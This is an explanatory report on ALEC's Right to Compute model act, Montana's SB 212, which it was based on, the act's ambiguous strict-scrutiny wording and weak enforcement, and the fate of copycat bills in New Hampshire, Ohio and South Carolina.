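# ALEC's Right to Compute Act and Jake Morabito's Case for It

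## What is the Right to Compute Act, and where did it come from?

The Right to Compute Act is a model state law that the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) adopted in the summer of 2025. ALEC is a membership organization of state legislators, companies and policy groups that writes model bills favoring limited government and free markets. It based the Act on a Montana law with nearly the same wording, passed in April 2025. The Act declares that the right to own property includes a fundamental right to own and use computing tools, such as AI. It would allow state and local governments to restrict lawful use of those tools only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Like every ALEC model, the Act has no legal force until a state enacts it.

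"Compelling interest" and "narrowly tailored" are the two parts of strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that American courts apply to a law burdening a fundamental right. Suppose a town bans political signs in front yards but allows "For Sale" signs. The ban singles out speech by its subject, so a court presumes it invalid unless the town can justify it. Tidy streets would not count as a compelling interest. Road safety might, but limiting the size and position of all signs would protect drivers just as well, so the ban would fail because it is not narrowly tailored. Ordinary rules about property and business need little more than a rational link to a legitimate aim. The government-relations firm MultiState noted in *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) that strict scrutiny puts the burden of proof on the government and is very hard to satisfy. A right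 to compute would extend that protection to chips, code and data centres.

### How ALEC makes a model policy

Conservative activists founded ALEC in 1973. When the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez studied the group in 2014 for *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, ALEC reported having about 2,000 legislators as members, most of them Republicans, along with several hundred companies and some conservative think tanks and philanthropies. Legislators paid $50 a year. Private members paid between $7,000 and $25,000, and their money financed most of ALEC's work. An ALEC executive told the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, that private membership started at $12,000 and that a seat on a task force cost another $5,000.

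ALEC develops its model policies in task forces, of which Ballotpedia's *American Legislative Exchange Council* counts eleven. Under the rules in ALEC's *Position Statements*, only an elected official may introduce a proposal, which then goes to the task force that covers its subject. Legislators and private members hear presentations and debate the text together. They vote separately, as Education Week (2012) described, and InfluenceWatch, an online directory of political groups, says that a proposal must pass both votes. Minutes from ALEC (2010) record that a bill in its telecommunications task force "passed both the private and public sector without opposition". A proposal that passes both votes goes to ALEC's board of directors, all of them legislators, for final approval. Company representatives have a separate advisory council.

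Accounts differ on how much power this gives business. Hertel-Fernandez concluded that private members appear to hold an important veto, and cited *New York Times* reporting on minutes that showed corporate members killing drafts most of the legislators present wanted. An ALEC policy director had also acknowledged that outsiders, including companies and lawyers, write most of the bills. ALEC stresses that only elected officials introduce and approve its policies, and that no model becomes law until a state's legislators have debated it and voted for it. Both accounts can be true, because legislators control the first and last steps, while private members can block a proposal in between but cannot adopt one on their own. ALEC's voting rules also don't specify who writes the draft that a legislator introduces.

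Hertel-Fernandez also studied which legislators use the models, combining leaked ALEC documents from 1995 with a survey of state legislators from the same year. ALEC bills were more likely to become law in states where legislators had few staff and little time for policy work, where they saw business as their constituency, and where conservatives governed. The sponsors tended to be Republican, conservative and junior. The study's explanation is that a part-time legislator with no research staff gets a finished bill, talking points and an expert witness at almost no cost. The data are three decades old and show only a correlation, but the explanation is plausible, and ALEC advertises those same services. Most of the model bills still fail. ALEC claimed that 826 were introduced and 115 enacted in 2009, about one in seven.

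The right-to-compute bill went from Montana to ALEC. Montana looks like a typical user of ALEC's model bills, though, since its legislature meets for only a few months every two years.

Jake Morabito leads ALEC's staff work on technology. His page on ALEC's website, *Jake Morabito*, lists him as Senior Director of Policy, overseeing the Communications and Technology Task Force, which handled the Right to Compute Act. He also directs ALEC's Center for Innovation and Technology, which advises lawmakers on tech policy. Because he is an employee and not an elected official, ALEC's rules don't allow him to introduce or approve model policies. He works with the legislators and companies on the task force and argues publicly for the policies they adopt.

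### From cryptocurrency to SB 212

The idea of a right to compute is older than Montana's bill. Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation* traces it to campaigns for access to cryptography, the techniques that scramble data so that only the intended reader can recover it, and then to the cryptocurrency industry's push for its own legal rights. Both Montana's law and the ALEC model still name cryptography among the tools they protect. By early 2024, Steve Cobb, a former New Hampshire resident working for an AI startup, was campaigning for a right to compute. He launched a website and developed a model policy well before ALEC had one. He was worried about a California bill that would have placed safety requirements on the most powerful AI models. The idea reached New Hampshire as a proposed constitutional amendment in 2025.

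In Montana, the right to compute grew out of cryptocurrency mining, in which computers secure the shared ledger behind a digital currency and earn new coins for it. Mining is noisy and uses a great deal of electricity, and local governments had begun to regulate it. The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 178* (2023), sponsored by the Republican senator Daniel Zolnikov, limited their power to do so. Under the current state code, in the Montana Legislature's *Right to mine digital assets* (2025), a city or county may not impose requirements on a mining business that it does not also impose on data centres. It also may not keep miners out of industrial zones, and it can stop people from mining at home only through existing noise ordinances. Other parts of the bill barred discriminatory electricity rates for miners and special taxes on payments in cryptocurrency.

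The Montana House voted that bill down 46–50 on 7 April 2023 and passed it 64–35 five days later, and Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on 2 May, according to Montana Free Press' *2023 Capitol Tracker* (2023). MultiState calls it the country's first right-to-mine law, but Blockworks' *Amid Pending State Mining Bills, One Has Become Law* reported that a similar Arkansas bill had become Act 851 on 13 April.

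SB 178 shielded one industry from a short list of rules, most of them local. Zolnikov's next bill on the subject, SB 212, set a general test for any state or local restriction on almost any computing tool. The bill fit his longer interest in limiting government's reach into technology. His *Major Legislation Sponsored and Passed* also lists a 2013 law requiring a warrant for GPS location data and the state's 2023 consumer privacy act.

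According to Pluribus News, SB 212 "emerged from the Frontier Institute", a free-market think tank in Montana that works on regulatory reform, cryptocurrency and energy. Boeh (2025), who writes for an allied group in South Carolina, said only that the institute "had a hand in the drafting" in *Montana Leads the Way on Digital Liberty. Will South Carolina Follow?* On either account, the institute did more than promote the bill, but it is unclear how the institute, Zolnikov and the legislature's own drafters divided the work. Tanner Avery, who ran the institute's Center for New Frontiers, told Pluribus News that the bill was partly a response to the more than 600 AI bills that state legislators had introduced the year before. Avery feared that duties on AI developers would crush startups and open-source models. The institute's founder, Kendall Cotton, was still promoting the law a year later.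 In *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal site Lawfare, Frazier and Cotton (2026) discussed why other states might copy it.

Early reactions to the bill were divided. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a market-oriented think tank in Washington, welcomed it because it would reverse the burden of proof and treat innovators as "innocent until proven guilty". Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI governance, called the concept "deeply out of touch" and pointed to polls in which large majorities wanted rules for AI.

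### The votes and the missing shutdown duty

LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025) gives the bill's full history. Legislative staff assigned a drafter on 23 September 2024, and Zolnikov introduced the bill on 24 January 2025. It passed its Senate committee 13–0 on 25 February and the full Senate 50–0 on 1 March. A House committee approved it 20–0 on 21 March, and the House gave final approval 61–38 on 28 March. Gianforte signed it on 16 April, and it took effect immediately, making Montana the first state to enact a right to compute.

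All eighteen Senate Democrats voted for the bill, but the final House vote split largely along party lines, with Republicans 58–0 in favour and Democrats 38–3 against (Olness and Dietrich, *2025 Capitol Tracker*, 2025). Supporters still call the result bipartisan, and James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025) cites "strong bipartisan votes". All eight Democrats on the House committee had backed the bill on 21 March, but only three Democrats in the whole chamber did so on 27 March. At least five committee members therefore changed their minds within six days, for reasons the roll calls do not record.

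By then the bill had lost its strongest safety duty. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) covered AI systems that wholly or partly controlled critical infrastructure, such as dams, oil refineries and electric substations. The deployer (the company or other body using the system) had to be able to disable the AI's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. The deployer also had to keep a plan for running the facility without the AI, review it every year and test it.

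The Senate committee took all of that out. The enrolled bill, the final text that went to the governor, requires the deployer only to develop a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system, taking into account a recognised framework such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It doesn't mention an off switch or an annual test. The duty also covers fewer systems, since it applies only to AI that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one. The title of the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025) still shows the change, with "shutdown capabilities" struck out and replaced by "a risk management policy".

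Zolnikov requested this change himself, according to the committee's marked-up copy of the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), which gives no reason for it. The nearest thing to an explanation is a general remark he made in the Daily Montanan's *Lawmakers look to build artificial intelligence framework for Montana*, which covered the Senate debate three days after the committee vote: "Let's open the door and then start restricting in a narrow, detailed way." That could explain a lighter duty, but it hardly explains dropping this one, because a shutdown requirement for AI that runs a dam is already narrow and detailed. An obvious possibility is that infrastructure operators pushed for the change, but that is only a guess.

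Two smaller edits instead loosened the limits on government. The enrolled bill drops the introduced bill's requirement that a compelling interest be "in public health or safety", and it removes fees from the list of government actions that the law covers.

Some descriptions of the law still reflect the old version. LegiScan's one-line summary describes the Act as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure". After the signing, westernmt.news' *Montana Leads the Nation with Groundbreaking Right to Compute Act* reported that the law included a shutdown mechanism and compulsory annual reviews, but it includes neither.

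### ALEC adopts the model

Three months after Gianforte signed SB 212, ALEC held its annual meeting in Indianapolis. More than 1,600 people attended, close to 500 of them state lawmakers by ALEC's count. MultiState's *AI Takes Center Stage at State Legislative Gatherings* (2025) reported that public and private task force members approved the Right to Compute Act there, along with two other model policies on AI. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an outside advocacy group, says in *Taxing Bias* (2025) that it wrote one of these, a ban on taxes aimed at AI, and that ALEC's public and private members then voted to adopt it.

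ALEC's board then approved the Act in August. That month, ALEC announced that its directors had finalised the 44 policies from Indianapolis, 35 of them new, and listed the Right to Compute Act under Morabito's task force. The James Madison Institute's article dates the adoption to 11 August 2025. Ballotpedia dates the board's vote to July, apparently treating the two stages as one.

The model's wording confirms that Montana came first. The R Street Institute report *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* calls ALEC's text "essentially identical" to Montana's. ALEC replaced the references to Montana's constitution with blanks for each state to fill in, and kept the recitals and four of the eight definitions. It also copied one of Montana's examples of a compelling government interest, making sure that an AI-controlled infrastructure facility "develops a risk management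 policy". Those words entered Montana's bill only with Zolnikov's February amendment, where they replaced a line about shutting the AI down. ALEC left out the section of Montana's law that requires anyone to write such a policy.

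## What does the text require, and could anyone enforce it?

ALEC's model Act consists of a few recitals, a finding, one operative sentence and a page of definitions and technical clauses. Almost everything depends on the operative sentence, Section 3, and its meaning is hard to determine.

### The right, the rule and the definitions

Section 2 declares the right to compute, but only as a finding, which is a statement of what the legislature believes. Findings help judges understand a law's purpose but don't normally impose duties.

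Section 3 applies strict scrutiny to restrictions on owning or using computational resources "for lawful purposes". That phrase presumably means purposes that are lawful apart from the restriction in dispute, since otherwise a county could escape the rule by declaring data centres unlawful. Ordinary crimes remain crimes, so a driver who speeds while following Google Maps still gets a ticket. Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes new technology, stress this point in their defence of these laws.

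The definitions are very broad. Computational resources are any tools or systems, "digital, analog, existing, or some other form", that help people process, store, send or use information. Read literally, that includes a filing cabinet. Government actions include laws, ordinances, policies, permits and administrative practices that restrict the "common or intended use" of such a tool by its owner or the owner's invitees. Government entities include the state, its counties and cities, and every branch of state or local government. On paper, the Act therefore binds the legislature too. An Ohio bill avoids this by naming only agencies and local governments. The Act also seems to cover a school district that makes pupils lock away their phones, since that policy restricts the common use of a computing device by its owner.

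A compelling interest must be "of the highest order in protecting the public" and impossible to achieve by less restrictive means. The Act gives four examples:

- ensuring that an AI-controlled critical infrastructure facility develops a risk management policy
- addressing conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
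- preventing or stopping common-law nuisances from data centres, meaning unreasonable interference with neighbours' use of their land, such as constant noise

The list of interests is open-ended, so courts could accept others. It doesn't include higher electricity bills, biased algorithms or catastrophic misuse of AI, so a government relying on one of those would have to persuade a judge that it qualifies.

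The text also leaves unclear how much a government gains when its aim is on the list. The list probably establishes only that the aim is important enough, because Section 3 separately requires the restriction to be necessary and narrowly tailored. A city could still argue that the legislature has already settled the question of less restrictive means for every anti-fraud rule, because the definition requires that no such means would work.

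### How Montana's law differs

The R Street Institute describes the two texts as "essentially identical." This is right about the operative rule, which has exactly the same wording in Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) as in ALEC's act. But Montana's enrolled bill bases the right on both the property and free-expression articles of the state constitution, while ALEC's finding mentions only property rights and leaves a blank for the relevant constitutional provisions.

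Montana's law also requires private parties to write a risk management policy for AI that controls critical infrastructure. The wide exceptions cover AI that performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a decision, most cybersecurity software, and chatbots whose terms of use prohibit unlawful content. A plan written under federal requirements counts as compliance. The law never defines the "consequential decision" that triggers this requirement, so it is unclear whether opening a dam's floodgates would qualify. It also sets no deadline for the policy and no penalty for failing to write one.

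Montana's law requires a risk management policy but not human oversight, because the Senate committee struck the shutdown requirement. Barkley and Chinault, however, write that right-to-compute laws often come with "risk management policies and human oversight requirements", and that Montana's "does exactly this".

ALEC's model lacks this duty, but it lists such policies as a compelling interest, so a state that adopted the model could still require them later. A regulator who wanted an off switch at a dam would have to go beyond that listed example and argue that preventing a flood is itself a compelling interest. The regulator should win that argument easily, but would still have to show that nothing less restrictive would work.

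### What does "which infringes" mean?

Section 3 has an ambiguity that could decide most cases. It describes government actions that restrict computing, adds "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression", and then sets out the test.

Read broadly, the added words are the legislature's declaration that restrictions on computing infringe property and expression rights, so every restriction must pass the test. Read narrowly, they limit the test to restrictions that infringe those rights, and a challenger has to prove the infringement first.

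The grammar favours the broad reading. Commas around a "which" clause usually mark it as a comment, and a drafter who wanted to limit which actions the rule covers would more naturally have written "that infringe". The singular "infringes" doesn't agree with "actions" either, which suggests that the drafter was thinking of restriction in general. Section 2 applies the same test to "any restrictions" without the clause. The list of compelling interests also supports the broad reading because it includes nuisance. Nobody has a constitutional right to create a nuisance, so a rule limited to constitutional infringements would hardly need to mention it.

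The best argument for the narrow reading is that, without it, the school's phone policy and a building code that requires sprinklers in server rooms would both face a test that courts normally reserve for things like censorship. Judges tend to avoid interpretations with results like that, and they also try to read a law so that every phrase has some effect.

But the narrow reading can leave the Act with almost no effect, because if "infringes" means "violates the constitution", the restriction is already invalid. A court could take a middle course and read "infringes" as "substantially burdens". An owner would have to show a real burden on property or expression, and government would then have to meet the strict test, even where constitutional law would ordinarily require much less. This reading would give the Act some effect without subjecting every sprinkler rule to strict scrutiny. It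 is uncertain whether a court would adopt it, but a legislature could remove the doubt by rewriting one clause.

### Who could sue?

Neither text creates a right to sue, provides for damages or legal fees, or puts an agency in charge of enforcement. None of the Act's seven sections in Montana's code deals with remedies. By contrast, the federal Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, which also imposes strict scrutiny by statute, expressly lets people use it as a claim or defence in court and obtain relief against the government.

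The omission probably doesn't make the right to compute unenforceable. State courts regularly decide whether a local ordinance conflicts with state law. A company could ask a judge to declare an ordinance invalid, or raise the Act as a defence if a city tried to fine it. Winning damages would be much harder without a clause that provides for them. This is inference from general legal practice, but one company is already testing part of it. Fairbanks (2026) reported in *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions* that CubCloud AI sued the city of Missoula on 4 November over a zoning change that blocks data centre development. The company argues that the change serves no compelling interest and isn't narrowly tailored. The Goldwater Institute, an advocacy group based in Arizona, represents it through the Big Sky Legal Project. The project's web page is on the site of the Frontier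 Institute, the think tank that contributed to the law.

Montana placed the Act in Title 2, chapter 10 of the state code, which might offer another route to court. The chapter covers "State Agency Actions Affecting Private Property", and SB 212 makes the chapter's provisions apply to the Act. The other part of the chapter is a 1995 law that requires state agencies to assess whether their plans would take or damage private property. That law includes a section headed "Suit to invalidate state agency action", according to Montana Code Annotated's *Private Property Assessment Act* (2015) and Counsel Stack's *Short Title* (2026). A computing company could argue that SB 212 lets it bring that kind of suit.

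That argument looks weak for most disputes about computing. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025), the 1995 law's central term covers only state agency rules, policies and permit decisions on land, water or other environmental matters. The argument might help a data centre operator if a state agency refused it a water permit, but the term doesn't cover city zoning or a licence to train AI. The law is also not intended to expand constitutional property protections, according to the text in FindLaw's *Purpose*. A city might argue that a chapter about state agencies doesn't bind cities, but that should fail because the Right to Compute Act names cities in its own definition of government entities.

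Under ALEC's model, states would put the Act in the equivalent part of their own codes, but the model omits Montana's instruction that the rest of the chapter applies. So any help from neighbouring provisions would vary from state to state.

### Can a statute protect people from the legislature?

Constitutional rights limit legislatures because a legislature can't repeal them by an ordinary vote, but the Right to Compute Act is an ordinary statute. A later legislature could repeal it or pass an AI law that conflicts with it, and courts generally give effect to the later and more specific law. The Act's definition of government actions includes "any law", but one legislature can't bind the next.

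The finding in Section 2 doesn't solve this problem. Legislators may believe that the right to property includes a right to compute, but the courts decide what a constitution means. If judges did recognise such a right, it would bind the legislature as a constitutional right, with or without the Act.

A broader objection is that free speech is valuable partly because it restrains the government that proclaims it and protects speakers the majority despises, and a statutory right to compute does little of either. Legislators can still restrict any computing they dislike and declare in the same bill that the restriction is narrowly tailored. The compelling interests the Act lists are mostly things voters already want government to regulate. In practice, the Act mainly restrains state agencies and local governments, and it strengthens the legislature's control over them, though it is written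 in the language of individual rights. On this view, supporters should either seek a constitutional amendment or drop the word "right" and specify which local rules they want to forbid.

The objection is correct about the legislature, but protection against other government bodies still matters. Local governments decide where data centres can go, and agencies write many of the rules that businesses have to follow. A company that can defeat a city ordinance benefits, even if the state could later impose the same restriction by statute.

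Barkley and Chinault answer a different criticism, that existing constitutional rights already protect computing. They argue that people often need to spell out an implicit right once a new technology becomes a target for regulation, and that a statute gives "courts, agencies, and future lawmakers a clear baseline". Their argument is persuasive for agencies, whose lawyers must consider the statute when they write rules. The baseline has only political force for future lawmakers, some of whom may hesitate to vote against something their state calls a fundamental right.

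So far, the baseline hasn't been very clear. *How Montana's 'Right to Compute Act' stymies data center regulation* (Vanderby, 2026) describes the confusion in Yellowstone County, where a company proposed a 5,000-acre data centre and more than 7,000 people signed a petition to require approval from two-thirds of voters for any such project. "We don't know what we have the power to do," said Mark Morse, who chairs the county commission. The Act isn't the only reason for the uncertainty. *Counties take different approaches to data center regulation* (Drew, 2026) reports that a deputy county attorney doubted the petition because of a recent Montana Supreme Court ruling, *Treasure County v. Edlund*, which held that a citizens' initiative on wind farms went beyond the county's zoning powers.

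Montana's earlier right-to-mine law is easier to apply. It bars counties from keeping cryptocurrency miners out of industrial zones, whereas under the Right to Compute Act a county has to predict what a judge will consider necessary.

### Three rules put to the test

The Act's effect depends on who makes a rule and on how a court reads "which infringes". Three hypothetical rules show how much the effect could vary. Their outcomes are legal inferences from the Act's wording, not court rulings.

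If a state agency required a licence to train AI models above a compute threshold (a set amount of computing power), the requirement would have to meet the strict test on the broad reading. Catastrophic misuse isn't on the list of compelling interests, but the agency could cite the Act's recital that some powerful computing "may pose a high risk to public health and safety". Narrow tailoring would be harder to show. Computing power is only a rough measure of danger, so the threshold would cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. A developer could also argue that safety tests or incident reports would serve the same purpose with less interference. The licence requirement would probably fail unless the agency had strong evidence that these alternatives were inadequate.

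On the narrow reading, the developer must first show that the licence infringes property or expression. The expression argument has some basis, since American courts have sometimes treated computer code as protected speech, but it isn't certain to succeed. Barkley and Chinault would count this kind of licence as an infringement without that showing, because it regulates access to computing power rather than harmful conduct.

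If the legislature itself created the licence, the new law would prevail over the Act on either reading. The developer would need a constitutional argument, and Montana's courts are willing to hear one. According to the Goldwater Institute's *Montana Entrepreneur Wins Right to Challenge Anti-Competitive Licensing Law* (2026), the state's Supreme Court recently allowed a businessman to challenge a licensing law that favoured established companies, though it did not strike down the law.

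**A county ban on new data centres** would probably fail on the broad reading. The county's best argument is that it may prevent nuisances before they begin. But a total ban would also exclude a quiet data centre on an industrial site, and noise limits or minimum distances from homes would deal with much of the problem. A temporary pause, such as the one-year moratorium that Missoula County adopted in July 2026, has a better chance, especially if the county uses the time to write narrower rules. On the narrow reading, even the ban might survive, because courts have long allowed local governments to restrict how people use land, though other limits on the county's zoning powers could still defeat it.

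CubCloud's case raises the same question. MATR's *CubCloud AI Challenges Missoula Data Center Zoning Rules* (2026) explains that Missoula used to allow data centres that took up less than half of a facility. CubCloud's computing equipment took up about 20 percent of its building. In October the city switched to a definition based on how a business uses its equipment. The change closed what city staff called a "loophole", according to *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations* (Weiss, 2026). Dave Roland of the Goldwater Institute argues that a rule broad enough to catch CubCloud can't be narrowly tailored to noise, light or pollution. His argument is strong on the broad reading, but if the city persuades the court to adopt the narrow one, CubCloud must first show that the zoning change infringes its property or expression. The city attorney has said that Missoula will defend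 the ordinance.

**A ban on fraudulent deepfakes.** Suppose a city makes it an offence to clone someone's voice to trick residents into sending money. The ban should survive whether or not the Act applies to it. The Act might not apply, since fraud isn't a lawful purpose. If it did, the city could rely on two of the listed interests, and a rule limited to deliberate deception for money is about as narrow as such a rule can be.

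A broader rule against AI-generated images in election campaigns would be much harder to defend, because it could also cover satire and images that fool nobody. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *HLLI Sues Montana Over Restrictions on Political Speech Featuring AI-Generated Images* (2026) describes such a dispute. A political committee mailed AI-generated pictures of candidates holding pride flags, to symbolise legislation they had supported, and sued Montana officials after candidates and their allies complained that the mailers broke state law. The committee may not need the Right to Compute Act, since political speech already has strong constitutional protection.

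## Which other states have taken it up, and what has happened since?

Montana appears to be the only state that has enacted a right to compute. Lawmakers in New Hampshire, Ohio and South Carolina have introduced bills. The New Hampshire bill passed the House in March 2026, but the Senate shelved it in May. The Ohio bill cleared a committee in June but had not had a floor vote by August. The South Carolina bill did not get past its first committee.

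### Which text did each bill copy?

Much of the wording in these bills could have come from either Montana's law or ALEC's model, because ALEC took most of its model from that law. The best clue to a bill's source is the duty to write a risk management policy for AI that controls critical infrastructure, which Montana's law includes and ALEC left out. That part of Montana's law refers to an "ISO/IEC 4200 artificial intelligence standard", which looks like a mistake, because the international standard for managing AI is number 42001. A bill that repeats the wrong number is almost certainly based on Montana's law.

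| Text | Date | Rights cited in its finding | Duty to write a risk policy | Standard number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montana SB 212 | Signed 16 April 2025 | Property, expression | Yes | 4200 |
| Ohio HB 392 (June 2026 text) | Introduced 7 July 2025 | No finding | Yes | 4200 |
| ALEC's model | Adopted August 2025 | Property | No | None |
| New Hampshire HB 1124 | Text of 1 December 2025 | Property, expression, privacy | No | None |
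| South Carolina H. 4657 | Prefiled 16 December 2025 | Property, expression | Yes | 4200 |

Ohio's sponsors introduced their bill before ALEC's members voted on the model, so they must have worked from Montana's text or a shared draft. In 2025, the James Madison Institute described the Ohio bill as an attempt to transplant Montana's framework. South Carolina's sponsors could have used ALEC's version, which was by then four months old, but their bill defines the same eight terms as Montana's law and reproduces its risk-policy duty, including the wrong number for the standard it cites.

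Only New Hampshire's HB 1124 looks like ALEC's work. It has the same four definitions as ALEC's model and no risk-policy duty. Business NH Magazine's *‘Right to Compute’ Bill Passes House While Proposed Data Center Precautions Flop* reported that it "mirrors language" in the model. One definition, "government action", is left over, since the rest of the bill never uses the term. Copying from ALEC is the simpler explanation, though a drafter could have produced something similar by trimming Montana's law, which, like the bill, cites free expression.

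### New Hampshire: from constitutional amendment to interim study

Representative Keith Ammon, a Republican from New Boston, sponsored CACR 6, a constitutional amendment on the right to compute. It dates from 9 January 2025, two weeks before Zolnikov introduced Montana's SB 212. Its title, as given in FastDemocracy's *relating to the right to compute*, provides that individuals' right to use computation resources "shall not be infringed". Unlike the model Act, the amendment would also have bound the legislature. A House committee voted 17–0 against it on 12 November 2025, and the House killed it by voice vote on 7 January 2026. The same day, Ammon's replacement, HB 1124, formally entered the House as an ordinary bill.

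The New Hampshire General Court's *House Bill 1124* (2026) resolves the "which infringes" ambiguity in ALEC's operative sentence. Under the bill, no government entity may restrict lawful computing "or otherwise infringe upon a person's rights" to property, free expression or privacy without meeting the strict test. The word "otherwise" implies that a restriction on computing is already an infringement, so a challenger would have had an easier case than under ALEC's model, and the state would have had to defend more ordinary rules.

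At the House hearing on 29 January, Ammon had an AI tool give audio testimony, which Barkley and Chinault think may have been a national first. Support for the bill came mainly from national groups. In *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act*, Hedger (2026) wrote for NetChoice, a trade association of internet businesses, that compliance costs can turn well-meant rules into bans in practice.

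Reason Foundation's *New Hampshire House Bill 1124 would guarantee the “Right to Compute”* (2026) praised the bill but asked legislators to narrow its exception for data centre nuisances. The foundation, a free-market think tank, worried that a town might approve a data centre and then, after an election, declare it a nuisance. It proposed that officials consider nuisance only before approving a project. That would protect investors, but noise is hard to judge until the machines are running, so neighbours would lose the town's help when they were most likely to need it.

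NH Cornerstone's *HB1124* (2026) counts 96 submissions of testimony against the bill, 11 in favour and one neutral, apparently Morabito's. FastDemocracy's *relative to the right to compute* names some of the people who sent them, and they seem to split between residents and national organisations. Twelve of the thirteen named opponents gave New Hampshire addresses, while three of the four named supporters wrote from Washington or Connecticut. The thirteenth opponent, Caden Rosenbaum, is probably listed as one by mistake, because he represented the Reason Foundation on Ohio's bill and Reason supported HB 1124. The count is a poor guide to public opinion because people choose whether to send testimony, but it shows that the bill had motivated and possibly organised opposition.

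The House committee backed the bill 15–0 on 3 March anyway. Eight days later the House passed it by voice vote on the consent calendar, a list of bills that members approve together without debate. *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026), a letter from ALEC's lobbying affiliate, ALEC Action, told senators that the House had approved it "unanimously", but a voice vote leaves no count to confirm that.

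Ammon explained the bill by comparing logic gates, the simple switches inside every computer, to letters of the alphabet. He argued that government needs a very good reason to stop people from combining letters, and that the same should hold for logic gates. The analogy works for a program that someone writes or publishes, but less well for a building full of servers, which draws power and makes noise regardless of what the gates are computing.

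Over the same two days, the House rejected a one-year moratorium on new data centres. It also voted 185–156 against a bill to create a special electricity rate class for very large users, which its sponsor said would keep data centres from raising residents' bills.

Senators were more cautious. The Judiciary Committee voted 5–0 to send HB 1124 to interim study, and the Senate agreed by voice vote on 14 May, according to the docket in the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026). Senator Altschiller explained in the New Hampshire Senate's *Senate Journal* (2026) that committee members objected to broad language "placing all aspects of computing as speech under the first amendment" and feared that the compelling-interest standard would interfere with existing laws, town zoning, consumer protection and the regulation of data centres.

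The first objection is imprecise, since HB 1124 relied on the state constitution and never classified computing as speech, though Ammon's alphabet comparison made it sound as if it did. The second objection is much stronger, because the bill covered existing rules as well as new ones, and a town defending its zoning would have had to show why a less restrictive rule wouldn't work. CubCloud is making that kind of argument against Missoula's zoning under Montana's law.

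Interim study lets a committee keep examining a bill after the session and recommend whether to try again. In the second year of a two-year legislature, as here, it also ends the bill, so supporters would have to introduce a new one in 2027. Senators use it as a gentle rejection. On the same day, they sent a bill on pharmacists to interim study because other legislation already dealt with the issue. Citizens Count's *Protect right to own and use computing resources* (2026) says HB 1124 "did not become law".

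Also on 14 May, the House shelved a separate proposal to stop towns from making rules specifically for data centres and to allow the centres automatically in commercial and industrial zones. Rains (2026) reported in *House sets ‘by right’ data center zoning bill aside in decisive vote* that Ammon moved to table it and a bipartisan majority agreed. New Hampshire's legislators turned down a more general limit on local control within hours of that vote.

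### Ohio's narrower version

Representatives Tex Fischer and Steve Demetriou introduced Ohio's HB 392 on 7 July 2025. The version that the House Technology and Innovation Committee reported in June 2026, the Ohio General Assembly's *Am. H. B. No. 392*, differs from Montana's law more than the other bills do. Despite its title, the Ohio Right to Compute Act, it declares no fundamental right. It bars state agencies and local governments from restricting lawful computing unless the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. It expressly exempts the General Assembly, which an ordinary statute couldn't bind anyway. It also drops the "which infringes" clause, so the test would apply to any restriction that state agencies or local governments place on lawful computing.

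In other respects, the Ohio text is easier on government than the model:

- A compelling interest under the model must be one that "less restrictive means" cannot achieve. Ohio's definition asks only whether government could achieve it without burdening computing at all, although the separate requirement of narrow tailoring remains.
- The infrastructure interest covers the "continued and reliable operation" of critical facilities. An agency that wanted an off switch for AI at a power plant could rely on that directly, whereas ALEC's list mentions only a risk management policy.
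- A fifth interest covers rules on how public employees use AI. Without it, a city that told its staff not to paste residents' records into a chatbot might have had to defend the rule under strict scrutiny.

Ohio's risk-policy duty is stricter than Montana's. The operator's policy must conform to a recognised framework, while Montana's deployer need only consider one. Ohio's duty also doesn't depend on a "consequential decision", the undefined term that triggers Montana's, and it has no special exemption for chatbots. But the Ohio bill sets no penalty for ignoring the duty.

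The committee held five hearings. The witness lists in the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* show eight supporters, three "interested parties" and one opponent. The supporters included the bill's two sponsors, the Ohio Chamber of Commerce, the Buckeye Institute, Americans for Prosperity's Ohio branch, the Abundance Institute, the R Street Institute and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance. The opponent was Helena Volzer of the Alliance for the Great Lakes, an environmental group. No city or county appears on the lists, which is surprising for a bill that would limit what cities and counties can do.

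FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* dates the committee's report to 10 June 2026. That week the Ohio House was preparing to vote on HB 646, the state's first set of data centre rules. GovTech's *Ohio Lawmakers Set to Vote on State’s First Data Center Rules* (2026) reports that the bill would halve a sales tax break for future data centres, set standards for their water use and make them pay their own connection costs. The two bills are compatible because HB 392 wouldn't limit rules the legislature makes itself.

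In August, the Ohio House of Representatives still listed HB 392 as reported out of committee but not passed. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the General Assembly's two-year term ends on 31 December 2026.

### South Carolina and beyond

The South Carolina General Assembly's *Bill 4657* (2025) is the closest of the three to Montana's law. Representatives Guffey, Pope and Oremus sponsored it, and the Palmetto Promise Institute, a think tank in the state, campaigned for it. The bill changes the operative sentence so that "infringes" agrees with a singular "governmental action", but it keeps the ambiguous clause.

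They also replaced Montana's definition of critical infrastructure with the federal one, which covers systems so vital to the country that losing them would seriously damage its security, economy or public health. Under that definition, the operator of a small local water plant could argue that it didn't need a risk policy, even if the plant's failure would be a disaster for the town.

The bill went to the House Committee on Labor, Commerce and Industry on 13 January 2026, according to the South Carolina General Assembly's *H. 4657* (2025). LegiPlex's *South Carolina House Bill H4657* (2026) showed no further action in mid-June, after the regular session had ended. Sponsors would need a new bill to try again, because 2026 was the second year of the state's two-year legislative term.

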